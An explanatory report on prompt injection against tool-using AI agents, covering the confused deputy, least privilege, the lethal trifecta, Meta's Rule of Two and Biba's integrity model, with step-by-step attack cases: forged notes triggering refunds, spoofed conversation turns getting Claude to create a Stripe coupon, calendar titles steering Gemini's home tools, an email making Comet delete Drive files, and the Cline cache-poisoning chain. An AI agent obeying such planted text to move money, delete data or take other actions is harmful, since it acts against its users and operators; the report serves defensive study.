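# Untrusted content with privileged actions, and over-fetching retrieval with weak access control, in AI agents

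## Agents, tools, retrieval and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. The tools are ordinary software that can, for example, search a company's documents, send email or edit a customer's record. Coding assistants are agents, and so are assistants that read a mailbox and draft replies.

An AI agent may mistake a stranger's text for an instruction. If the agent also has a tool that can make consequential changes, the stranger can use that tool through the agent. Many agents also fetch documents before they answer. When an agent fetches more than the task needs, and the document store's permissions do not prevent this, any message the agent sends out can leak secrets.

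### One pass through the loop

Suppose an accounts clerk tells an agent to answer a supplier who wrote about an overdue invoice. The agent has tools to read the clerk's email, search the company's contracts, send email and update the supplier register. The developer has also given it a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before every conversation.

The model does none of this work itself. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, the model only emits a structured request, and other software carries it out. For the clerk's task the exchange runs roughly like this:

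1. The application sends the model the system prompt, the clerk's request and a description of each tool.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. Here it asks for the supplier's latest email.
3. The application runs the call, using an access token for the clerk's mailbox, and obtains the text of the email.
4. The application sends the whole conversation back to the model, with the tool call and its result added at the end.
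5. The model either makes another call, perhaps a search of the contracts, or writes its final answer.

A model's context is the text it reads at each step. By the last step, the context holds the system prompt, the clerk's one-line request, some passages from contracts and the supplier's email. The contract passages came from retrieval, which searches a store of documents and places the results in the context. The email is untrusted content, meaning that someone other than the user or the operator could have written or altered it. Anyone who knows the clerk's email address can add text to the context by sending a message.

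The developer may not be able to screen those words before they reach the model. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and page fetching, on its own servers and passes their results back to the model before the developer's software receives a response.

The credential in step 3 matters as much as the text. The mail server checks that the token is valid and the request is well formed, but the request does not record whose words led to it. Checking the format does little to help. AI Engineer's *AI Security*, an overview for software developers, gives the example of a request for an employee's salary. A format check can confirm that the employee number is a string of characters, but not that the requester may see the salary.

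### Prompt injection and where the idea came from

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. He asked it to translate a sentence from English to French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore the directions above and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, and did so again when he added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection.

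Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, which has a reliable cure. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. If a program builds a query by joining strings, whatever a visitor types into a form becomes part of the command. The visitor can type a closing quotation mark followed by an order to delete a table, and the database will run it. The cure is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command. Willison hoped for a similar model interface, with the instruction in one field and the data in another. One OpenAI model already had two such fields, and injections placed in the data field still worked. By April 2023 he had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architectures of the time. He had already written in *I don't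 know how to solve prompt injection*, four days after naming the attack, that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection.

The attackers in these early cases typed directly into the system, and the results were mostly embarrassing. For instance, strangers got a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot to post threats. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described an attack it called indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a code library instead of typing them into the system, and an innocent user's request causes the application to fetch them.

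Researchers tested prompt injection on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by hiding instructions in parts of a web page that a browser does not display. They also built mock applications on GPT-4 with tools for search, email, an address book and a memory. In one demonstration, a poisoned email led the mock assistant to read the address book and send the same text onward, as a computer worm does. In another, the model saved part of the injected text to its memory, and a new session retrieved it when the user asked about the last conversation. The mock tools returned prepared content and touched no real systems. The demonstrations showed that the attack could work on the models of early 2023, but they give no success rate for current ones.

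A prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though the text's author has no authority to instruct the model. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distinguishes this from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its maker's rules. He thinks developers who confuse the two assume the risk is an embarrassing answer, which is the vendor's problem, and miss the danger to their own users.

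### Why the model has no dependable marker

Language models have no separate fields for instructions and data because they work by continuing a single text. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) describes an agent's work as the growth of one long document, to which the user, the model and the tools all add. An application can wrap an email in a note saying that it is for information only, but nothing guarantees that this will work, because the note is more text in the same document. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the model doesn't distinguish data from instructions internally. It only predicts the next token, a word or word-fragment, from everything before it. A recruiter's system that scores CVs can therefore end up following a hidden line in a CV that tells it to approve the candidate.

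Chat models use special tags to mark off the system prompt, the user's messages and the output of tools, and developers train models to treat tool output as information, not commands. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether that distinction survives inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to identify which tag surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same each time, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the probe to text written like a user's message but placed inside tool tags. In one model, the style outweighed the tag, with the probe putting the probability of user text at about 88% and of tool output at about 9%.

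The same measure correlated with attack success. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the least measured confusion and 70% of the time in the group with the most. Ye and colleagues also note that a model may ignore a planted command either because it recognizes the text as tool output or because the command resembles an attack from its training. The second kind of resistance can fail when an attack uses unfamiliar wording.

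*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data. Careful prompting, automated prompt optimisation and fine-tuning all failed to produce a model that separated the two reliably and stayed highly useful. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful, but not as a hard security boundary.

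Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it could not, for any model that passes trusted and untrusted text through the same internal pipeline. Imagine an observer who has only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must guess whether it came from a trusted source, when both answers are equally likely. The lowest error rate anyone can achieve is

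P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the representations of trusted and untrusted text: 0 if the two distributions are identical, 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, the best possible observer still errs 1% of the time. For ordinary mail that might be tolerable. An attacker, however, can hunt for wording that lands in the overlap.

The theorem is weaker than it first appears. For single words the overlap is certain, since a common word starts out as the same vector wherever it occurs. For the representations that matter, in which the model has combined each word with its surroundings, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and cite successful attacks as support. Their other argument, which is more modest and harder to rebut, is that no finite amount of training can guarantee that a model will behave alike across the unlimited number of ways to encode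 one message, though a low failure rate remains possible. They also exempt systems in which software outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

Some researchers are still trying to build a marker that separates instructions from data. *LLMON* (2026) proposes a markup language in which a command names, by identifier, the one instruction to carry out and the data to use. After training on it, models bound the right instruction more than 83% of the time, far more often than untrained models. That still allows a failure rate of up to about one in six, and the test used distracting instructions rather than an attacker who adapts. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) makes the markers out of reserved tokens that ordinary text cannot produce, so an attacker cannot forge one in an email. But the model still has to follow the markers, which it learns to do from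 examples, whereas a database enforces the separation in its parser.

### What an attacker can damage

Security engineers classify the possible damage as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it, and the clerk's agent would breach it by mailing contract prices to a competitor. Integrity means that only authorised changes happen, and the agent would breach it by replacing a supplier's bank details with an attacker's. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. Greshake and colleagues noted that an injected instruction to start a long, pointless background job would be enough to harm availability.

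Unauthorized changes to data can be serious even when no data is stolen. Saltzer and Schroeder observed in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, that an intruder can alter information without ever seeing it. For example, an attacker can change bank details without knowing the old ones.

### The confused deputy and least privilege

In the bank-details example, the attacker has no access to the register, but the agent does. This pattern is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named it, using an example from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also tell the compiler which file to write its debugging output to. One user gave it the name of the company's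 billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing information was lost.

Hardy traced the fault to a compiler that drew authority from both its user and its own licence and could not keep the two apart. The code was correct when it was written, but became wrong when someone later granted the compiler extra permission. Each tool an operator connects to an agent extends the agent's permissions in much the same way.

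Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The compiler would use one capability for its statistics and another, supplied by the user, for the debugging output, and could not confuse the two. This works because the compiler has separate code for each purpose. An agent's model, however, receives instructions from both the clerk and the supplier in a single context. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises developers to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

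Planning for the worst leads to the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder also set out. Every program and every user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. They valued the principle mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it suits a deputy that will sometimes be confused. To read one supplier's mail and send one reply, the clerk's agent does not need write access to the register.

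The right limit is hard to find because the model picks its tools as it goes, and nobody can list in advance exactly what it will need. Privilege also has several dimensions. AI Engineer lists the kind of operation, the records involved, the destination, the duration and the accumulated effect, and warns that read-only access to a whole service can still expose private records unrelated to the task. David C reports a simpler rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that a model's privileges should drop to a party's level while it processes text from that party. Under this rule, an agent with a stranger's email in its context could not access the register at all.

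### The lethal trifecta

The best-known summary of the danger is the lethal trifecta, which Willison published in June 2025. It names three capabilities that let an attacker steal data when one agent combines them:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally

The untrusted content supplies the instruction, the agent's access supplies the data, and the external channel carries the data away. Removing any one of the three blocks the attack. Even loading an image or clicking a link can send data out, because the web address can contain the data. Willison cites a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting service, that combined all three in one tool. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, access private repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had found.

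Willison's trifecta is a clear and useful account of data theft, but it covers only data theft. AI Engineer points out that an agent without the full trifecta can still give corrupted answers, make unauthorised changes or exhaust resources. In one of Willison's own examples, an attacker emails an assistant and asks it to forward the owner's password-reset messages and then delete them from the inbox. The forwarding is theft and needs all three conditions, but the deletion needs no outbound channel, so an agent cut off from the rest of the internet could still carry it out once the email arrived. Meta's later Rule of Two, a guideline for agent builders, counts changes of state alongside external communication.

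Two questions remain. What can an attacker do through an agent when no private data is involved? And what happens when an agent collects far more private data than its task requires?

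## Why untrusted content and a privileged tool are enough for harm

An attacker can steal money through an agent even if the agent reveals no secrets. For example, an online shop might have a support agent that reads messages customers send through a form on the shop's website and can issue refunds of up to £500. For each message, the shop's software opens a new session and gives the model the returns policy, the message and four tools, which look up an order, issue a refund, reply to the customer and pass the case to staff. The refund tool requires an order number, an amount and the account to pay. The policy allows the agent to refund an item once the warehouse has it back, and requires it to pass doubtful cases to staff.

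### From a hostile message to a paid refund

An attacker buys a coat for £480, keeps it and writes to the shop. The message opens with an ordinary complaint about the fit, followed by a paragraph that looks like an internal note from the returns desk. According to the note, the coat has reached the warehouse, the customer's card has expired, and the agent should send £480 to the bank account listed.

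1. The form accepts the message, which is plain text from a real customer with a real order number.
2. The shop's software places the whole message in the model's context, after the returns policy.
3. The model looks up the order. The record shows the sale and no return, which is normal in the day or two before the warehouse updates it.
4. The model takes the forged note as word from the returns desk. It emits a call to the refund tool with the order number, £480 and the attacker's account.
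5. The software checks the call. The order exists, the amount is within the £500 limit, and the account number has the right number of digits.
6. The software adds the shop's credential for its payment provider and sends the request. The provider recognises the credential and pays.

Everything except the fourth step works as its designers intended. The later checks do not establish who decided that the refund was due, so the agent becomes a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example.

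The customer was entitled to ask for a refund but had no authority to declare that the coat had been returned. The message becomes an injection at the point where the customer claims that authority. A careless clerk might also believe the message, but a clerk who received forty versions of it in one evening would probably tell someone. This agent handles each message in a fresh session, with no memory of the others.

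Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, describes a similar fraud at an insurer. The attacker files a claim and buries instructions in the document to treat the claim as verified and pay €4,800 to a certain account. The claims agent reads the document as part of its normal work and calls the payout tool with the attacker's amount and account. Both examples are hypothetical, but researchers and attackers have also steered real agents into unauthorised actions.

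### What the attacker needs

The shop provides both the contact form, where the attacker can write to the model, and the refund tool. The attacker then has to find one message whose instructions the model follows.

A low success rate may not save the shop, because messages cost almost nothing to send. If each message succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n messages succeeds is

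1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message has a 1% chance of success, a hundred messages give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one refund. At 0.1%, it takes a thousand messages to reach the same chance. In *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta (Without Ruining Your Agents)*, a talk on how the payments company Stripe contains its agents, Bullen (2026) argued that even a 0.1% failure rate is too high to rely on. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real ones are not. The shop may notice a burst of odd messages and block the sender, or the attacker may learn from each refusal.

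Pairing a stranger's text with a payment tool does not guarantee a loss. If the model never obeyed an injection, the coat fraud would fail. Anthropic has claimed nearly that level of resistance for its coding agent, Claude Code. In August 2026 Willison discussed a test commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in a mode that automatically screens risky actions. He said he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. The shop has only the model's resistance to prevent a message sent through the contact form from moving money out of its bank account.

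The attacker doesn't need to steal the payment credential to get a refund. The shop's software holds the credential and attaches it to any refund request that passes the checks, so neither the attacker nor the model ever sees it. Keeping keys out of a model's context helps prevent theft of the keys, but it doesn't prevent this attack. The attacker doesn't need private data either, because the order number comes from their own receipt.

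The attacker doesn't need the agent to reply. They can check a bank statement to see whether the message worked, and someone who only wanted to hurt the shop might not check at all.

The attack also doesn't need the trifecta's outbound channel. If the shop stopped the agent from browsing the web, loading images and sending email, the refund would still go through, because the shop has to let its software reach the payment provider. Harm is possible even without a payment, which is arguably a kind of outward communication. If the agent could also edit stock records, a message could cause it to list every coat as sold out, and the shop would lose sales even though no data or money had left its systems.

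### How injected text steers the agent

In the coat fraud, the forged note changes which tool the agent uses. The missing return would have led the agent to pass the case to a member of staff, but the note leads it to pay instead.

A less noticeable attack changes one argument of a tool call without changing which tool the agent calls. Suppose a customer has returned a lamp and the shop owes her £300. When the agent looks up her order, the record includes the courier's delivery notes, to which someone has added a line saying that the customer has changed banks and giving a new account number. The agent calls the right tool with the correct order and amount, but pays the wrong person. Checking whether the refund was justified is unlikely to catch this, because the shop did owe the customer the money.

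An attacker can also profit from a call that the agent doesn't make. Suppose a shop's policy requires the agent to refer a customer to staff for a second refund claim within a month. The attacker writes in the second claim that a supervisor has already reviewed it, and the agent skips the referral. Software that inspects tool calls cannot catch this omission on its own, because there is no call to inspect. The shop would need a separate check outside the model that counts claims and makes the referral.

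A tool call that is harmless on its own can do damage when the agent repeats it many times. In another of Blue41's examples, the insurer's agent has a lookup tool that calls a paid service. An attacker injects text instructing the agent to look up all previous claims one at a time and to retry whenever a lookup fails. The insurer's bill rises, the service starts rejecting requests from its account, and staff can no longer process legitimate claims. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common software risks, calls this "unbounded consumption".

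Repeated calls also weaken per-call limits. The shop caps each refund at £500, but step 5 doesn't compare a refund with earlier ones or with the price of the goods. If a message obtained ten refunds of £490, each call would pass and the shop would lose £4,900.

### Grading privileged actions

In March 2026, Bullen, who heads AI security at Stripe, told a conference of AI security practitioners that bad writes are simpler than data theft because they need only untrusted content and the ability to take a sensitive action. According to *Lethal Bifecta*, a reference page that draws on the transcript, he noted that this combination had no official name and said, "lacking something better, I will call this the lethal bifecta." The name does not appear on his slides. The combination is also called the "deadly duo", a name whose origin is unclear.

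*Lethal Bifecta* argues for keeping the pairing separate from the trifecta because the defences against them barely overlap. For example, reviewing sensitive actions does not stop a web request that quietly sends data out.

Much depends on which actions count as sensitive, as Bullen acknowledged. His rule of thumb was that an action is sensitive if it changes a live system, sends a message or communicates broadly. That covers the shop's refund and leaves out the order lookup. It also puts a polite reply to a customer in the same class as a payment of £480, so a shop deciding where to spend its caution needs finer grades. Three properties matter most:

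- Reversibility is whether the shop can undo the action, at what cost, and how soon someone has to notice.
- Reach is how many people, records or systems one call can affect.
- Value is what one call can cost.

The table grades the agent's present actions and some that the shop might be tempted to add.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Reach | Value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | One order | The cost of the lookup |
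| Reply to the customer | Not once the customer has read it | One person | Small, unless the reply makes a promise |
| Give store credit | Yes, until the customer spends it | One account | The amount of the credit |
| Refund the card that paid | Sometimes | One order | The price of the order |
| Refund a new bank account | Rarely | Anyone with an account | £500 per call |
| Edit the returns policy | Yes, but not the refunds already paid under it | Every customer | No fixed limit |

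The two kinds of refund use the same tool and credential, but they should be graded differently because one argument, the payee, differs. If the software could send money only to the card that paid, the coat buyer might still keep both the coat and the £480, but a stranger who had never bought anything could not collect a refund. A shop that grades whole tools will miss this distinction, so it has to grade each call together with its arguments.

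Reversibility also depends on the kind of harm. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, notes that recovery tools can restore files but not privacy. The slides recommend close scrutiny of actions that are irreversible and have effects outside the system, and more freedom for reversible work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes stay contained. A bank transfer falls between lost files and lost privacy, because the shop may get the money back if someone notices quickly and the receiving bank cooperates.

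A rough formula for the expected loss shows how the grades combine:

L = n × p × k × v × (1 − r)

Here n is the number of hostile messages, p the share that succeed, k the number of calls each success sets off, v the value of one call and r the fraction the shop recovers. A thousand hostile messages with a success rate of 0.5%, one £480 refund per success and no recovery would cost the shop £2,400. If each success set off ten refunds, the loss would be £24,000. The £500 ceiling limits only v. The formula is a simplification, because a richer target draws more attackers, which raises n, and some harms have no sensible price. But it shows that the shop can reduce its losses even if it cannot improve the model.

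### An integrity rule

Security engineers worked out long before language models existed that low-trust data must not determine a high-consequence action. The refund agent breaks this integrity rule. The lethal trifecta is based on the secrecy rule that private information must not reach people who have no right to see it. A system can obey the secrecy rule and still break the integrity rule.

The secrecy rule grew out of work for the American military. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) set out a mathematical model of computer security that precisely defined "security" and "compromise". As later writers stated the rule, every program and every item of data has a secrecy level. A program may read only items at or below its own level, and may write only to items at or above it. Information can therefore never move to a lower level of secrecy.

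The secrecy rule prevents the data theft in the trifecta, because an agent that reads confidential contracts works at a high secrecy level and so may not write to a public web page. But the rule permits every step of the coat refund fraud. The agent may read the customer's message because the message is not secret, and it may write to the payment system because that system's secrecy level is at least as high as the agent's.

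*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report by K. J. Biba for the US Air Force, added the missing half, which is control over who can change data. Its example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many routine programs need to read the database, so it can't be very secret, but military logistics would depend on its accuracy in a national emergency. A single secrecy level cannot let everyone read the database while letting almost no one change it. The shop's returns policy needs the same protection. Anyone can read it on the website, but a stranger who could edit it could take all the shop's money.

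Biba therefore gave data a separate integrity level, based on the damage that an unauthorised change could do. He also distinguished direct attacks, like stabbing someone, from indirect ones, like poisoning their food. Breaking into the shop's payment system is a direct attack, and passwords are a defence against it. The coat buyer's message is an indirect attack, because the agent takes it in and then does the damage itself. Biba pointed out that to stop an indirect attack, the system must know at each access where the data came from and how it got there.

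One of his policies, the low-water mark, fits agents closely. Write i(s) for the integrity level of a program s and i(o) for that of an item o. Whenever the program reads the item, its own level becomes

i′(s) = min(i(s), i(o))

and it may change an item only if i(o) ≤ i(s). A program is thus never more trustworthy than the worst thing it has read. Biba proved that, under this policy, no chain of reads and writes can carry information from one item to another of higher integrity, however many programs handle it on the way.

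Suppose the shop's agent starts at level 2, the same level as the returns policy and the payment system, and customer messages are at level 0. The agent stays at 2 after reading the policy, but drops to 0 after reading the coat buyer's message. When it then calls the refund tool, the system refuses because the agent's level is now below the payment system's.

The policy would also refuse every legitimate refund, since each one starts with a customer's message. Biba conceded that the low-water mark is disagreeable in practice. A program can lock itself out of the items it needs, and the only way to recover is to restart it. For an agent, that means starting a new session without the customer's message.

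Another of his policies, the ring policy, avoids this problem by letting a program read anything without losing its level. That is safe only if the program handles bad input correctly. A shop that lets its agent read strangers' messages and then issue refunds has in effect chosen the ring policy. It relies on the model to handle bad input correctly, which the model fails to do when a prompt injection succeeds.

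To be workable, the rule must define precisely what it means for data to "determine" an action. A customer's message has to be able to start a refund, but it need not decide whether the refund is due, how much to pay or where the money goes. The shop can confirm the return from the warehouse record and take the amount from the order and the payee from the original payment. The customer supplies an order number, and the software checks that the order belongs to that customer. Whatever the coat buyer writes, they will then get the £480 only after sending back the coat. However, an honest customer whose card really has expired must wait for a member of staff, and the division works only if software outside the model enforces it.

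The integrity rule also applies to data theft. In Blue41's terms, an agent has sources, where data enters, and sinks, where data has an effect. In the trifecta, a confidential source and an untrusted source meet at the outbound channel, which is a sink. The theft is also an integrity failure, because the untrusted text determines what the agent sends and to whom.

### The dispute over the Rule of Two

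Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) appeared on 31 October and sets developers a simple test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advised, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

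If a task needs all three within one session, the agent should not act unsupervised. Meta asks for either a person to approve its actions or some other reliable check.

Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox. Any of three changes would block the theft. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work without sensitive data or systems, which removes B. It could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which removes C. Meta expected an injection to have "no meaningful impact" on an agent with A and C but no access to sensitive data or systems.

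Meta's original diagram, described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), showed the properties as three overlapping circles, with the centre labelled "Danger" and each overlap of two circles labelled "Safe". Two days later, in *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) praised the rule for covering the harms that his own trifecta left out. On further thought, he objected that "Safe" was the wrong label for the overlap of A and C, because an agent that reads untrustworthy text and can change state may do harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data. He regretted that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

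Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied on Hacker News that B covers access to any sensitive system, not only private systems or data. An agent without B may write and communicate freely, but not with any system that matters to its user's security. For example, it might run in a tight sandbox or in isolation from live systems. Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk".

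The refund agent is a good test of how much of this disagreement is about definitions, because the answer depends on what B means.

| Design of the shop's agent | If B means private data only | If B includes any sensitive system | Can a hostile message produce a payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads full messages and pays refunds | A, B, C | A, B, C | Yes |
| Reads messages without personal details and pays refunds | A, C | A, B, C | Yes |
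| Reads messages without personal details and changes only a test copy of the accounts | A, C | A, C | No |

The middle design matters most because a developer who thinks of B as private data, as the trifecta would suggest, could remove names and addresses, count two properties and wrongly believe the agent is safe. The agent would still pay the coat buyer. On Ayzenberg's reading, the payment system is itself a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. If every privileged action counts as access to a sensitive system, any agent with A that can take such an action also has B and C, and Willison's example is no longer a counterexample.

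That keeps the rule valid, but counting properties adds little for this kind of harm because the refund tool supplies both B and C. Removing either means taking away the tool or isolating it from real money. The test is then whether untrusted text can trigger a consequential action, which is the pairing Bullen later named. Developers who already ask that question gain little from counting to three, and those who don't may misread B. Willison's criticism of the diagram was therefore fair, even though Ayzenberg's reply answers it logically.

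The broader definition resolves only part of the disagreement. Ayzenberg's standard is harm to the agent's own user, but an agent can also harm other people. Meta's example of A with C is a web research assistant that runs in a sandboxed browser without the user's logins, fills in forms and sends requests to arbitrary addresses. Injected text could make it submit a thousand fake complaints to somebody else's website without involving any system that matters to the user. Meta lists the spread of spam among the threats the rule does not address, and describes the rule as a supplement to principles such as least privilege.

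The properties are also hard to separate in practice. In notes on Meta's post *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security practitioner asked how a developer is supposed to tell untrusted spam from sensitive private email when both arrive in the same inbox. The shop has the same difficulty, since a customer's message may contain both a home address and a forged note.

The same practitioner wondered whether "change state" includes an agent's own memory, which could matter a great deal for agents that keep notes between sessions. Suppose the shop splits the work between two agents. One reads customer messages and can only write short notes in a case file. The other never sees a message, but reads the case files each night and pays the refunds they support. If the shop regards the case file as a harmless notepad, the first agent has A and C, the second has B and C, and both comply with the Rule of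 Two. The coat buyer's forged note can still get from the message into the case file and lead the second agent to pay a refund. Biba's low-water mark would block the payment only if the case file inherited the message's low integrity level. Meta similarly suggests filtering what coding agents read according to who wrote it. In the shop, that would work only if the software still recorded the coat buyer as the author after the first agent had rewritten the note.

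## Cases in which injected text led to unauthorised actions

In the best-documented cases, an attacker sent an agent an ordinary message that got it to misuse a tool. Researchers staged most of these attacks on their own accounts or in test set-ups, but at least two affected real users. Four of the six cases below involved only hostile text and a privileged tool. The other two, which involved the coding assistants Cline and Amazon Q, also depended on misused credentials.

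### Attacks that needed only a message and a tool

In July 2025, three researchers at General Analysis, an AI security company, showed that a text message could make Claude create a $50,000 coupon in Stripe. *Claude Metadata-Spoofing Attack*, a reference page on the demonstration, describes a business owner who has connected Claude's desktop application to iMessage and Stripe. Anyone who knows the business's phone number can write to the owner, and therefore to Claude. Claude created the coupon through the Stripe connector, which uses the owner's secret key. The attacker needed only the phone number and the iMessage connector's open-source code, neither of which is private.

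The researchers first sent a plain request for the coupon. Claude treated a payment request from a customer as unusual and asked the owner to confirm it. The connector gives the model each message's unchanged text along with the date, the sender and a note of whether the owner wrote it, so a sender can type extra labels into the message. The researchers exploited this by sending a single message containing seven invented turns of conversation, most of them labelled as the owner's, in which the owner seemed to have approved the coupon already. Claude created the coupon immediately, and the owner could see the call only as a log entry.

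In the first attempt, the model itself decided to ask for confirmation, based on the conversation it could see, so a forged conversation was enough to remove that step. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that the style of a text can outweigh the tag around it. *Claude Metadata-Spoofing Attack* records no fix to the connector and argues that the labels should reach the model through a channel senders cannot write to.

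In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants by planting instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. The attacker must know the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar must accept the invitation, which depends on its settings and sometimes on whether the attacker and victim have been in contact before. The assistants acted through tools for Google Calendar and Google Home, which controls household devices, under the victim's own account. The calendar and home attacks needed no private data, although other attacks in the study stole some.

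When the victim asked Gemini about the week's events, it read the planted event title along with the genuine ones. In one demonstration, Gemini then deleted an event at random. In others, it switched on a boiler, opened the windows or turned on the lights.

The attacks on the home had to get past a barrier that Google had built to contain this kind of problem. Gemini's main model plans the work and hands parts of it to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and another for the home. These agents cannot call one another, and each has a private context. But the calendar agent has to send its findings to the main model, and these included the planted title. The title contained an instruction to wait until the user typed something like "thank you" and then use the home tools, so a polite reply from the victim switched on the boiler.

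*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses another attack from the same study, points out that the event title has no effect until the user asks about the calendar, so activation is not guaranteed. Nassi and colleagues rated the harm from a deleted event as minor, because the user can easily reschedule it, and the harm from an open window as severe, because a burglar could climb through it.

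The study was a demonstration on the working product, and the researchers attacked only their own accounts. They reported the flaws to Google in February 2025 and agreed to its request for 90 days to fix them. Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, classifiers to detect injected text, and stricter handling of web addresses. It called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

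Rousseau (2025), in *From Inbox to Wipeout*, used an email to inject instructions into Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. The test was for Straiker, which sells security for AI agents. The attacker sends an email that looks like a colleague's request to tidy up a shared drive. Later the user asks the agent to check the inbox and complete any recent organisation tasks. The agent finds the email and deletes files from Google Drive, using the access the user gave it. The attacker never sees the files, and no data has to leave the account.

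The agent did not ask for confirmation before deleting the files. Straiker calls the attack a "wiper", but Rousseau's screenshot shows the files in Google Drive's trash, where an owner who noticed in time could still recover them. Straiker also calls it "zero-click", although it depends on the user making a request. Nassi and colleagues classed their own attacks, which also depend on a user request, as half a click.

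Rousseau attributes the agent's compliance to the email's polite tone and numbered steps, but gives no figures comparing it with blunter emails. The user's request may explain the compliance just as well. The user asked the agent to carry out whatever tasks it found in the inbox, without specifying whose, so anyone who could send an email could give the agent a task. Rousseau mentions no fix by Perplexity. She recommends that agents ask the user before each mass deletion.

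The fourth case had real victims. By the start of June 2026, hackers had taken over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot for access. Willison, who had trouble believing the story until several sources verified it, describes a video in which a hacker gave the bot the target's username and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The bot could change the address as part of account recovery, using Meta's authority over its users' accounts. The hacker needed no private data, and offered to supply a confirmation code, presumably one that Meta would send to the new address, which the hacker controlled.

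Willison thought this hardly counted as prompt injection, since the hackers simply asked. But like the coat buyer, they claimed an authority they lacked, because only an account's owner may give it away. Willison does not report how Meta repaired the bot. He advises other developers never to let a support bot complete an account takeover in one step.

### Attacks that also used the software supply chain

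The attack on Cline, an open-source coding assistant developed on GitHub, began with an injected instruction and ended with an unauthorised software release. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an agent, running on Claude, to sort GitHub issues (bug reports and requests). Security researcher Adnan Khan found in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could steer this agent through the title of an issue, because the maintainers' workflow copied the title into the prompt.

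The tool that acted was a shell, which runs any command the model gives it. It worked under the permissions of the sorting job, which looked modest. The job could read Cline's code and edit issues, but it could not change the code or see the keys for publishing releases. Khan worked out how an attacker could get those keys anyway:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a package.
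2. The agent installs it, and the package's installation script runs the attacker's code.
3. That code fills the repository's cache, a store of files that automated jobs share, with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub then discards the genuine files.
4. The attacker's code puts altered files in their place.
5. The nightly release job loads the altered files, which send its publishing keys to the attacker.
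6. The attacker uses a key to publish their own version of Cline.

Only the first two steps involved prompt injection. The injection needed no private data, but the rest of the attack depended on stealing keys, and the attacker published the release without the agent's help. GitHub's permissions limited what the sorting job could change directly, but they did not stop a more privileged job from using files the sorting job had left in the cache without checking them. The cache resembles the case file in the shop with two agents.

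Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, and his attempts to reach Cline over the next five weeks failed. Meanwhile, his test of the attack on a copy of Cline's repository was publicly visible. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used archived GitHub records to recover an issue from 28 January whose title copied Khan's method. The account that opened the issue, "glthub-actions" (with an L in place of the I in "github"), closed it about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error".

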